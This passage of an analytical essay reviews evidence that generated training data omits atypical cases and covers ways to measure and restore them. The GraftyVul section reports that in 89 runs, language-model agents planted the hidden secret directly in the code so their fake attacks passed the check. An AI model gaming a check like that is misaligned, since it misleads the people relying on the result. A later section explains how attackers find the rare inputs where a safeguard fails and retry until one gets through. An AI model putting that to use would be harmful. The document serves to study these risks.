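| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 80% | 43% | 68% | 55% |
| Kept when an attacker altered the picture | 34% | 5% | 13% | 4% |
| Kept with blur, snow and similar damage | 66% | 34% | 67% | 43% |
| Kept with two unusual features in the setting | 39% | 44% | 63% | 54% |

Models trained on generated pictures were much more vulnerable to attack and to damaged images. Singh and colleagues think the weakness on damaged images arises because real photographs are often blurred or noisy and generated ones rarely are. If so, this is a direct example of a model failing on a kind of case that its training data lacked.

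The last row is the closest to atypical cases, since it covers familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, such as an aeroplane in a forest. Training on generated pictures did no consistent harm here. The ResNet-50 trained on them kept a larger share of its accuracy than its counterpart, possibly because the prompts for its pictures deliberately supplied unusual settings by placing each object in a randomly chosen location. But the prompts for the CLIP pictures also included random locations, and that model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than its counterpart. The ResNet-50 trained on generated pictures also started from a much lower accuracy, so it was not the better model despite keeping a larger share.

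### Newer generators can make worse training data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer, better image generators would solve the problem. It compared 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each produced 100,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object, prompted only with the object's name. The team then trained the same classifier from scratch on each set.

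| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on real pictures | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newest generators were clearly worse than the oldest, though the decline was not steady from one release to the next. The newer ones drew more attractive pictures that followed the prompt more closely, but their pictures of each object varied less. The same-source test in the last column ranked these three generators in exactly the wrong order.

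Real photographs had an advantage here because they came from the same collection as the test pictures. That doesn't affect the comparison among generators, where only the generated pictures differed. A small classifier, bad labels in the test or hard test pictures would have hurt the results for every generator equally.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues recovered part of the loss by replacing the bare names with detailed captions of real photographs. The captions mentioned backgrounds, camera angles and other objects that the generators had not varied by themselves. This is only partly comparable to replacing a disease name with a full patient history, because some of the decline came from fine texture, which better captions hardly improved and which has no obvious equivalent in a written case.

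For text, there is less evidence on whether better generators help. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion at rewriting web pages into training data. But rewriting preserves much of the original content, so the result may not apply to models that invent cases.

### Textbook-style text and real case reports

Kang and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to reference texts. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch on web pages, reworded web pages or newly generated textbook chapters, and measured how well each model predicted many other kinds of writing. Models trained only on reworded pages did about as well as those trained on the originals, but models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse.

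The same language model had written both, so machine-written text was not harmful in itself. They differed in how much of the original material they kept. However, textbook prose also differs in style from most of the test documents, which would raise the error even if the chapters covered every topic. With enough training, a mixture of one-third textbook chapters and two-thirds web pages beat web pages alone. The chapters were explanations rather than cases, so the experiment is more relevant to what a model misses when it learns only from textbook-style writing than to patient cases generated from a reference entry.

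In medicine, the closest thing to a direct comparison comes from *MedCaseReasoning* by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who turned published case reports into 14,489 diagnostic questions, each with the doctors' own reasoning. They fine-tuned several models on 13,092 of these questions, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and MedReason, a version of the same model that other researchers had already trained on medical reasoning generated by larger models. The table shows how often each version named the right disease on the first attempt.

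| Training of the Llama model | New questions from case reports | Cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Generated reasoning | 24.8% | 16.9% |
| Case reports | 27.8% | 16.9% |
| Both | 30.3% | 17.9% |

On questions from the same source as the case reports, training on case reports led to scores three points higher than training on generated data, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two did equally well on the journal cases, which neither training set was built from. Doctors usually publish a case because it is rare or complicated, so this is evidence against the idea that generated training data always leaves a model unable to handle unusual patients.

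The comparison was not designed to test that idea and has several weaknesses as a test of it. Wu and colleagues used MedReason unchanged, so the two training sets may have differed in size and in the diseases they covered. A language model had also reformatted the case reports. And the comparison included no typical patients, so the scores can't show whether either kind of training widened the gap between typical and atypical patients.

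### What a large model may already know

Developers usually fine-tune a model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of other text, which may include case reports, court judgments, patients' forum posts and discussions of software bugs. The model could therefore have learned about heart attacks without chest pain before being trained on any generated cases. Training on typical cases then adds little to its knowledge of atypical ones, but doesn't necessarily remove any.

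This could explain why Llama did about equally well on the journal cases after either kind of medical training. It would also fit the results of Kang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch and found that they did worse when textbook chapters were their only source. Zhang and Pavlick similarly argue that a large generator may have learned enough about the world to avoid some of the biases in human-written data.

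Earlier knowledge offers limited protection, though. Llama 2 had learned from a vast amount of text before Zhang and Pavlick trained it on their biased set, but its accuracy on the exceptions still collapsed. A model can also have knowledge that it doesn't use well. The image model that Geng and colleagues fine-tuned had already been trained on the 2 billion pictures they searched for relevant examples, so its training data probably included many of the aircraft. Training it again on the relevant pictures still raised its accuracy by almost 18 points.

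The harm from generated cases probably depends on the starting model, so a result from a small detector or an image classifier may not hold for a leading language model. A developer can at least test the model on atypical cases before and after fine-tuning. If it recognised 60% of them before and 45% afterwards, the training harmed its performance on those cases, even if its overall score went up.

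### The missing experiment

The direct comparison that the medical studies lacked is missing here too. For medicine, it would need at least five versions of the same model:

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | Measures what the model already knows. |
| Cases generated from textbook entries | Represents the usual pipeline. |
| Published case reports | Tests a source with many unusual patients. |
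| Ordinary hospital records | Tests a source with patients in realistic proportions. |
| Hospital records of typical patients only | Isolates the effect of leaving out the others. |

The four training sets should cover the same diseases with the same number of cases, and be similar in format and length. Case reports should form a separate set because they are written to record what textbooks omit. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (2025) chose them as training text for that reason. But case reports have the opposite bias, so a model trained on them might suggest rare diseases for ordinary patients.

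The last row matters because generated cases differ from real ones in more than which patients they include. If a model trained only on typical records failed on atypical patients as badly as the textbook-trained model, the missing cases would be the likely cause. If it did as well as the model trained on all the records, the cause would more likely be something else about the generated cases, such as unrealistic wording or wrong details. Geng and colleagues made the same separation by adding artefacts to real pictures.

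Equal numbers are hard to arrange because generated examples can repeat each other. Lago and colleagues found many near-duplicates among theirs, so 10,000 generated patients may contain far fewer than 10,000 different ones. The result may also depend on the number chosen. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, a 2026 study of text classification in many languages, found that human-labelled and generated examples were about equally useful up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human-labelled data kept improving the results, while the gains from generated data levelled off. The experiment should therefore run at several sizes, including one very large generated set, since the main attraction of generating cases is that it is easy to make many of them.

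All five versions would then diagnose the same real patients, whose illnesses doctors had confirmed independently. Clinicians would sort the patients into typical, atypical and combined cases before the models were tested, using rules fixed in advance. The rules would have to allow for patients who belong in both of the last two groups. The test also needs people who turned out not to have the disease, because a model could catch every atypical case of meningitis by flagging it in everyone with a headache. Doctors should diagnose the same cases from the same information, to show which ones are hard for them too.

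The patients' cases should also date from after the original model's training, or published accounts of them may have been in its training data. This is feasible, since more than 500 of the case reports that Wu and colleagues collected were published in 2025.

Finding enough atypical patients would take the most work. A researcher would need up to about 400 atypical patients to distinguish a model that recognises 50% of them from one that recognises 60%. If 30% of patients are atypical, that means confirming and sorting more than 1,300 patients, and combined cases might require more. The rare-disease test built from hospital notes had only 145 patients.

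## How can the missing cases be found and put back?

Developers can look for gaps in a generated dataset before training on it by counting how often each feature appears and comparing the results with real records or published figures. If 95% of the generated meningitis patients have all three classic signs, the dataset has too few atypical cases, because only 39% of the Dutch patients had all three.

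### Counting features and their combinations

Counting signs one at a time can miss the problem. A generator could match the Dutch figure for each sign, 71% or 72%, while the share of patients with all three was anywhere from 15% to 71%. At 15%, no patient lacks more than one sign, and at 71%, almost every patient has either all of them or none. The developer therefore also needs to count combinations of signs, and how symptoms combine with age, treatment and other illnesses.

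Features that are completely missing are easier to detect, because generating many cases takes little effort. If 5% of real patients have a feature and the generator matched that rate, 59 generated cases would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the feature never appears in several hundred cases, the generator almost certainly produces it far too rarely.

The comparison also has to be detailed enough to reveal missing rare cases. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, condensed 50,000 contacts with Germany's medical on-call service into 514 written test cases. When they grouped symptoms into 13 broad categories, 12 were within one percentage point of their real frequency. Yet 20 of the 121 individual symptoms appeared in none of the test cases. Each of the 20 occurred in under 0.5% of real contacts,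 so leaving them out hardly changed the frequencies of the broad categories.

Catch-all categories deserve particular attention because they are likely to contain the uncommon cases. *SynGP500*, the set of 500 synthetic Australian general practice notes, includes a comparison with a national study of why patients see their doctors. Most categories match to within one or two percentage points, but "Other" makes up 40.4% of real complaints and only 28.1% of synthetic ones, a drop of almost a third. The dataset's creator attributes this to a deliberate emphasis on conditions in the training curriculum for doctors, but uncommon complaints may still be underrepresented.

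### How many atypical cases a test needs

Counting shows what the data lacks, but only a test on real cases shows whether the gap harms the model. The test should report recall on typical and atypical cases separately, and the atypical group has to be large enough to give a usable figure. If the true recall is p and the developer wants to know it to within d (with 95% confidence), the number of cases needed is about

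n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a recall near 80% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 atypical cases. If 5% of cases are atypical, a random sample would need about 4,900 people with the disease to include that many. If 30% are atypical, about 820 are enough. A test with only 50 atypical cases has a margin of 11 points, so if the measured recall is 80%, the true recall could be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

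Searching for atypical cases takes less work than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. For example, a hospital could search its records for confirmed meningitis without fever and have clinicians read the results. If half of the results were atypical, the clinicians would read about 490 records instead of 4,900 to find the same number of atypical cases. But a search finds only the kinds of unusual patient that somebody thought to look for, so a modest random sample is still worth having. The developer can calculate overall recall by weighting the recall on typical and atypical cases by their real shares, here 95% and 5%.

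### Starting from cases that happened

The most direct remedy is to replace the reference text with records of real cases. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of simulated consultations, includes 415 patients from articles in the *American Journal of Case Reports*, which mostly covers rare or puzzling patients. The rest are 1.3 million simulated DDXPlus patients and about 68,000 real emergency patients.

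A program converts each case into a list of facts, and a language model trained to write like a chatbot's users turns each fact into sentences that a patient might say. During a consultation, another model answers questions by choosing only from these sentences. Unlike the gatekeeper models that invented abnormal test results, this model cannot add a textbook symptom that the real patient lacked.

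One of the patients has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. In the published example, an examiner that asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history diagnoses a tension headache, while one that asks about jaw pain, a tender scalp and eyesight gets the right answer. A written case that listed all the symptoms at the start would not test whether the examiner asks the right questions.

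Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet trained or compared models on the dataset, so the benefit of the added cases is unknown. The case reports also make up only about 0.03% of the patients, so they would have little effect on a model trained on the whole set unless the developer gave them extra weight. The proposed scoring gives a model credit for asking about symptoms that the Human Phenotype Ontology lists for the disease, with the most credit for the most frequent ones. A model that asks the right question about an atypical patient could get little credit, because the scoring relies on the same kind of reference text whose gaps the case reports are supposed to fill.

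Routine records also help because they include ordinary patients in realistic proportions. Seidel and colleagues used one year of contacts in which callers, website users and walk-in patients answered a structured set of questions. They answered before anyone knew the diagnosis, so their answers are free of the hindsight that makes many written cases too easy.

The team reduced 50,000 contacts to 514 cases by grouping contacts with similar answers and building one representative case for each group. A program started with the contact closest to the group's centre, adjusted its answers to bring it closer still, and then added answers to further questions. GPT-4.1 wrote up the result. Each case is weighted by the number of real contacts in its group, so a developer can estimate how many real patients an error would affect.

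The method is much better at covering many different complaints than at covering atypical versions of each. A case at the centre of its group is typical by construction, and Seidel and colleagues acknowledge that rare or atypical presentations may be under-represented. The same tendency distorted the patients' ages and sexes. Women made up 57% of the real contacts but 71% of the weighted cases, while children aged 9 to 13 fell from 2.2% to 0.2%. The team also dropped 79 small groups and kept a small group only if every contact in it was an emergency. A developer who wanted atypical cases could draw extra ones from the edges of each group and from the dropped groups.

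The 514 cases are meant for testing triage software, and the records they are based on contain no confirmed diagnoses. The records can show how often people report a headache without fever, but not how many of those people have meningitis.

### Moving real flaws into new programs

Security researchers can also start from real cases, and they can check the result in a way that doctors can't. In *Grafty Vul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) took flaws that a security company had found in its clients' software and recreated them in other working programs. In one demonstration, they started with a public flaw in a service that creates databases. The service pasted the user's chosen password straight into a database command. Their system, GraftyVul, built a feature with the same mistake into a web application that creates accounts for business customers.

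A script first hides a secret in a program. Language-model agents then plan a change that makes the program vulnerable, write the code and attack it. An attack counts only if it reads or alters the secret in the changed program and fails on the original. The changed program must also pass the existing tests. This check is far stronger than asking another model whether the code looks vulnerable.

Even so, it let through many fakes. Of 1,361 completed runs, 301 produced a program that passed. People inspected these and found that in 89 of them the agent had located the secret and written it directly into the new feature, where the attack could pick it up. That left 212 usable programs. A run cost $2.69 on average, so each usable program cost about $17 in computing, not counting the time people spent on inspection.

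The 212 programs cover 23 types of weakness in five programming languages, and they retain some characteristics of the source flaws. Three people tried to match each program in a sample to one of ten possible source flaws, and they were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the host programs are demonstration and reference applications, which are probably simpler than software like FFmpeg. The source flaws also came from automated scanners, so the collection leaves out flaws that those scanners miss. Ram and colleagues used the programs to test a repair tool and did not train a detector on them, so the earlier result with generated examples of rare weaknesses is still the better evidence on training.

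### Specifying the variation in advance

A developer with no real cases can still decide what should vary and write that into the instructions. *SynGP500* draws on the curriculum and national statistics, and also gives each note a setting, such as a telehealth call, a home visit or an Aboriginal health service, and a location, from a city to a very remote area. The location affects the treatment. For example, a patient with a major heart attack in a city can have the artery reopened with a stent, while one in a remote area gets a clot-dissolving drug and a flight to hospital.

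The notes also imitate different doctors' writing habits and describe some patients who misunderstand their illness or can't afford treatment. One patient with impetigo, a skin infection, calls the sores "cold sores" and has been treating them with an old, unidentified cream.

This realism has not been properly tested on a downstream model. Training on the notes raised the F1 score of a program that recognises medical terms from 0.606 to 0.695, but the test used 19 fictional notes written by the doctor who created the dataset. Recognising terms is also much easier than diagnosing the patient. The release includes no children and omits the rarest conditions, which the framework leaves for later. Nine settings and seven levels of remoteness give 63 combinations, so the 500 notes provide an average of about eight per combination, before any variation in the illness.

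The same approach can specify the illness itself. For bacterial meningitis, a program could first draw whether the patient takes immunosuppressive drugs. It would then draw whether the patient has a stiff neck, using the lower rate in the Dutch data for patients on the drugs, and continue through the remaining signs. The language model would receive the finished list and write the note without adding any symptoms. The program would therefore choose the features, instead of a model that tends to produce likely text. The difficulty is finding the frequencies, which researchers have published for only some diseases.

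### Prompting for variety

Where no frequencies exist, developers can prompt the language model for more variety. The simplest method is to put a different attribute in each prompt, such as an age, an occupation or a second illness. Another is to request several answers at once, such as five patients, each with a probability. This encourages a range of answers, whereas a request for one patient tends to produce the most typical one.

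Lingo and Chhajer built a more elaborate system, Dynamic Context Evolution, to stop a model from repeating itself over hundreds of requests. The model estimates the probability that another model would produce each idea, and the system discards those rated 10% or higher. It also rejects near-duplicates of ideas it has already accepted. Before every request, it rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories, and adds an instruction that varies, such as to reverse an assumption that earlier ideas shared.

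The system costs about $0.50 per thousand ideas. In three runs on sustainable packaging, near-duplicates of early ideas made up 5.6% of late ideas with ordinary prompting and none with the system. For exam questions, the share fell from 34% to zero. The system rejects ideas using the same similarity threshold that defines a near-duplicate, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. The number of distinct clusters is better evidence of variety. The system produced 17 or 18 clusters of packaging ideas in every run, while ordinary prompting produced 2 to 17.

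The model's own probability estimates were a poor guide to how typical an idea was, since they had almost no correlation (−0.065) with how close the idea was to the average of the whole set. With patient notes, the duplicate check could even do harm. Two notes about meningitis that differ only in whether the patient has a fever would probably count as near-duplicates, and the system would keep only the one that came first.

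Lingo and Chhajer also trained classifiers on the ideas, with mixed results. With the number of categories held fixed, the classifier trained on the system's packaging ideas had a slightly higher F1 score than the one trained on ordinary ideas, 19.3% against 17.1%. For exam questions, the score fell from 83.8% to 12.7%, partly because filtering had left only 54 training examples instead of 355. Loosening the duplicate threshold raised it to 44.9%. Each classifier's test data came from the same set of ideas as its training data, so repetitive exam questions also made the test easy. None of these experiments involved medicine, law or security, and none measured whether the added variety resembled the variety among real cases.

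### Generating from a model's mistakes

Some developers find cases where a model fails and generate more like them, because variety for its own sake may produce many cases that the model already handles well. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues did this for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). They collected training questions that LLaVA got wrong and the stronger GPT-4o got right. They then used GPT-4o to suggest why LLaVA had failed and to write new questions that required the same kind of reasoning, along with descriptions from which an image generator made the pictures. They also used GPT-4o to grade the results and kept only those with the top grade.

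On a test that requires general knowledge about a picture, 607 failures led to 9,009 generated examples. Adding them to LLaVA's usual training data raised its score from 57.0 to 61.3, while adding 9,009 real examples lowered it to 54.3. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because relevant real examples rarely do harm. On a test about text-heavy images, the same number of real examples led to a slightly higher score than generated ones, 31.6 against 30.8. The gains on the general-knowledge test also levelled off quickly, as nearly fourteen times as many generated examples raised the score only to 61.5.

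This method needs real, labelled cases to start with, because testing a model only on textbook cases reveals only its mistakes on those. It also needs a stronger model that gets the answer right. When every model makes the same mistake, as most did with extra fingers, the method misses the case.

The agent in *Autodata* adjusts the difficulty of each question until a small model can learn from it. It made questions about computer science papers harder. Legal questions generated in the ordinary way from court opinions and similar documents were too hard. The small model scored 0.159 out of 1 on average, and on many questions all its attempts scored zero. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. The agent rewrote the legal questions until the average score rose to 0.283, taking about five rounds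 for each question it accepted.

Training on 2,800 of these questions raised the small model's score on a separate legal benchmark from 0.280 to 0.441. The same number of ordinary generated questions raised it to 0.377, and a model about a hundred times larger scored 0.404 without the training. This is good evidence that difficulty matters, as the difficulty-graded questions from German statutes had also suggested. The benchmark scores don't separate out atypical disputes, so they don't show whether the training helps with those. The agent may even remove some atypical disputes, since it tries to simplify any dispute that the small model always gets wrong.

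### Keeping some real examples

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested how many human-written examples a developer can do without. They used eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about one. They had GPT-3.5 generate new examples from the same texts, then gradually replaced the human-written examples with these while keeping the total number the same. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples.

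Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it considerably. In a closer look at training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human-written ones reliably gave better results than using none on most of the datasets. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples to a generated set helped as much as adding more than 17,000 generated ones. At that rate, human labelling is the better purchase unless a human example costs more than about 85 times as much as a generated one.

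These figures are encouraging for a developer with a small budget, but the gains may have little to do with atypical cases. If 5% of real cases are atypical, 125 random examples contain about six, too few to teach a model much about them. The human examples came from the same collections as the test, so they may mainly have taught the model how those collections phrase questions, since the generated questions were longer and copied more wording from the source text. Ashok and May did not score unusual examples separately, and the models date from 2024. Mixing real X-ray reports into generated ones did not restore the variety of what the model wrote.

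A developer who can afford only 125 real cases could deliberately choose perhaps 100 atypical or combined cases and 25 typical ones. This would put far more of the missing cases into the training data for the same money, but the developer would then have to correct for their exaggerated share. No study described here has tested this approach.

### When more variety does harm

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* that moderately diverse generated data helps when labelled data is scarce and that highly diverse data hurts. However, they also fine-tuned three models on generated data alone, using seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing stories. Test error fell as diversity rose, though it stayed higher than with real data.

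The realism of the additional variety seems to be what matters. In the story task, the most diverse set was further from the real stories than the least diverse set, by the study's measure of distance. Zhu, Lin and colleagues measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences that were distinct. That share can rise without any new kind of case, as the vocabulary of the glaucoma notes did. Their warning is therefore a reason to compare generated variety with real variety, but a weak argument against adding atypical cases that really occur.

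Invented atypical cases may also be false. A language model asked for a case of meningitis without fever, a stiff neck or confusion may write about a patient with only a mild headache. The note is labeled meningitis, but nothing in it supports that diagnosis, and a model trained on many such notes learns to predict meningitis for everyone with a headache. GraftyVul produced 89 fakes even though its agents had to demonstrate a working attack. Medical notes have no equivalent test, and no court rules on invented legal disputes. Clinicians who reviewed some of the German triage cases found contradictory timelines and conflicting risk factors, even though those cases came from real answers.

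Generating cases from published case reports or tables of measured frequencies reduces this risk, because these sources provide evidence for each unusual feature. If the only instruction is "make it atypical", the unusual features are guesses. An expert should review them, which uses up some of the savings that made generated data attractive.

### Correcting for too many unusual cases

Even accurate atypical cases cause false alarms if the training data contains too many of them. Suppose a hospital sees 6,030 people who have a fever and a headache but no stiff neck, and 30 of them have meningitis. Confusion affects 60% of those with meningitis and 2% of the others. To teach a model about such patients, a developer trains it on 1,000 with meningitis and 1,000 without, with the same rates of confusion in each group.

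| Patients with no stiff neck | With meningitis | Without meningitis | Real probability of meningitis | Probability in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 18 | 120 | 13% | 97% |
| Not confused | 12 | 5,880 | 0.2% | 29% |

If the hospital investigates everyone with an estimated risk of at least 10%, a model that has learned the training data's probabilities flags all 6,030 patients, and 6,000 of those are false alarms. A model with the real probabilities flags 138 patients, finds 18 of the 30 with meningitis and raises 120 false alarms.

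Reweighting restores the real probabilities without discarding the added cases. Each training case counts as the number of real patients it represents, which is 30/1,000 = 0.03 for a case with meningitis and 6,000/1,000 = 6 for a case without. The 600 confused patients with meningitis in the training set then count as 18, and the 20 without it count as 120, so the probability of meningitis is again 13%. The developer can also leave the training unchanged and correct the model's answers by dividing the odds of meningitis by 6/0.03 = 200. Odds of 600 to 20, or 30 to 1, become 0.15 to 1, or 13%.

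Large weights make the estimates less stable. In this example, 20 generated patients represent 120 real ones, so a few unrealistic notes among the 20 would noticeably change the result. Reweighting also doesn't find the 12 patients with meningitis who are not confused. The hospital could lower its threshold to catch them, but it would then have to investigate 5,880 more people who don't have the disease, unless it had another sign or test to tell the two groups apart.

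The weights also depend on where the model will be used. Among people with a fever and a headache, meningitis is much rarer in a general practice than in an emergency department, so a model weighted for the hospital would still raise too many alarms in the practice. Reference texts don't supply these local frequencies, so even a developer who generates every training case needs real records to estimate them.

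## Why do missing atypical cases matter for AI safety?

The number of errors a diagnostic model makes matters less to patients than the harm those errors do. The expected harm per case is a sum over groups of cases,

H = Σ p × e × h,

where p is the group's share of all cases, e is the model's error rate on the group and h is the average harm from one error. Suppose 5% of cases are atypical. The model gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 2% of typical cases, and an error on an atypical case does ten times as much harm.

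| | Share of cases | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.019 |
| Atypical | 0.05 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.150 |

The model is right 96.6% of the time, but atypical cases cause 0.150/0.169, or 89%, of the expected harm.

With figures like these, a model can become more accurate and more harmful at the same time. Suppose further training on typical cases lowers the error rate on them to 1% but raises the error rate on atypical cases to 35%. The overall error rate falls from 3.4% to 2.7%, while expected harm rises by 9%.

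The 89% depends on the assumptions. If all errors did equal harm, atypical cases would cause 44% of the total harm. If the model were wrong on 2% of both groups and only the harm per error differed, they would cause 34%. Both figures are still far above 5%.

The assumed share of atypical cases is modest, since estimates for internal medicine go up to about 30%. There is also evidence for the higher error rate, most clearly from the anatomy test, but not every system shows it. Microsoft's diagnostic system did as well on very hard journal cases as on more ordinary ones.

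The tenfold harm is the weakest assumption. In one group of the Brazilian heart attack patients, those without chest or upper abdominal pain died in hospital about seven times as often as those with typical chest pain. That doesn't mean each missed diagnosis does seven times as much harm, because a missed diagnosis harms a patient only to the extent that a correct one would have helped.

### Dangerous cases hidden under one label

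A single label often covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately, so the average hides poor results on one kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but a radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

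The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the patients had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected how well the model did on them. These patients needed the model least because they were already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

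This model was trained on real X-rays, so real data can also contain too few of the cases that matter. A textbook entry describes the collapsed lung itself, and a generator working from that entry might have produced fewer X-rays with chest drains.

In a second example, a model caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 in one part of the thigh bone's neck and 90.0% of 38 subtle ones. These rates imply that about seven of the twelve fractures the model missed were among those 81, which made up 13% of the total.

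A model can recognise some rare groups easily, and its errors on difficult groups may do little harm. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal images showed metal implants, yet the model recognised these best, with an AUROC of 0.98. It did worst on joint wear, at 0.76, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter clinically because joint wear is seldom urgent. The harm calculation therefore has to include how rare, how difficult and how dangerous each group is.

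Developers can look for hidden groups by having experts label them in advance, reviewing errors, or having a program cluster similar cases. In the chest X-rays, simple clustering separated a group with many errors from a group with few. In the first group, 17% of collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 84% in the second. In the bone X-rays, clustering found almost nothing useful.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that audits by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, miss failures caused by image features that no one recorded. Clustering can miss these failures too, because training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label, and the hidden group may differ in that variation.

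When developers know the groups in their data, they can train a model to do better on the group where it performs worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, Σ pL, where p is a group's share of the data and L is its average loss. GroupDRO, which *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes as the standard method, minimises the largest L of any group, however rare the group is. It needs labels that show which group each case belongs to, or a good approximation of them, and it needs cases from every group. If a generator never produced a case of meningitis without a fever, there is no loss to minimise for that group, so reweighting can't help.

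### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

Wrong answers do less harm if they come with low confidence scores, because a person can then check them. This requires good *calibration*, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right.

A model can be well calibrated on average and badly calibrated on atypical cases. Suppose the model in the harm calculation gave every answer 96.6% confidence, which matches its overall accuracy. It would be right on only 70% of atypical cases, so its confidence there would be almost 27 points too high. If the hospital had a doctor review only the answers with less than 90% confidence, the doctor would see none of these errors. The false reassurances in the X-ray reports that He and colleagues studied are dangerous for the same reason.

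Yuksekgonul and Zou (2023) found in *Beyond Confidence* that predictions for atypical inputs and rare classes were less accurate and more overconfident than others. Adjusting for how atypical each input was improved the confidence estimates of image classifiers and language models. It also improved a skin lesion classifier's performance across skin tones, even though the method had no information about skin tone.

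Yuksekgonul and Zou use "atypical" to mean statistically rare, not different from a textbook description. A model trained on textbook cases could still use their method to flag patients who resemble none of its training cases, but it would probably miss patients who look like typical cases of another disease. When early meningitis looks like influenza, for example, the model would not flag the patient because its confidence would not be low and the patient's features would not be unusual.

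### When someone chooses the case

The harm calculation weights each group by how often it occurs. But an attacker can submit only the kind of input that the system handles worst, however rare that kind normally is. For a safeguard that faces attackers, the relevant error rate is therefore closer to the highest rate in any group than to the average.

Suppose a safeguard always fails on a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of ordinary traffic. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to its average error rate, so a developer could easily overlook it. But an attacker who knows about the weakness can exploit it every time, and even one who doesn't could find it by sampling ordinary requests at random. That would take about 1,000 attempts on average, which a program can easily make.

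Repeated attempts can get past a safeguard even if it fails only some of the time. If it stops 70% of attempts of a given kind and the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will succeed.

The worst-case figure is too pessimistic for many real systems. The developer may block an account after a few suspicious requests, or have a second safeguard with different weaknesses. An attacker may be unable to tell whether an attempt worked. These defences limit the number of attempts or the value of each success, but they don't remove the gap. Attackers have a reason to look for it, since they already depart from documented patterns to avoid detection.

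An AI agent can also reach unusual situations without anyone steering it there. Suppose each step of a task has a 0.1% chance of leading to a situation its training didn't cover. A ten-step task then has a 1% chance of reaching at least one such situation, and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance.

### Why a rare group may need an example of its own

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) offers a theory of why models need to see rare cases. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, while many are rare. Feldman assumes that a model often can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.

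In a training set of n cases, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Such a subpopulation might have a true frequency of about 1/n, common enough that learning it will help with future cases, or it might be so rare that it will almost never occur again. One example isn't enough to tell which, so the best strategy is to learn the label of every such example, including some that turn out to be useless.

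Feldman proves that, on average,

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × m,

where m is the expected number of these single examples that the trained model still gets wrong. The quantity τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set.

His worked example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training cases. The second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training cases are the only example of their subpopulation. A model that learns nothing from these cases loses roughly 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%, of future cases. With ten equally common classes, it would guess a tenth of those correctly by luck, which reduces the loss to about 7%. That is substantial compared with the lowest possible error in this example, which is about 15%.

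The theory helps explain why privacy protection can make models less accurate for rare groups. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets the case right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Some privacy methods prevent memorisation by limiting how much a model can learn from any one person's record. In one experiment he cites, such a method lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Developers who generate cases from reference texts, often also for privacy, leave out individual examples altogether.

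The theory assumes, rather than proves, that rare groups always need examples. A language model trained on a wide range of text may have learned about painless heart attacks before it is trained on any cases. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

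Fewer examples are most likely to be enough for cases that combine rare features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that a simple model that adds up the effects of separate features can handle combinations of rare features it has never seen together, even if each feature appeared only once in training. The bound on the extra error grows with the number of rare features and with the noise in the labels.

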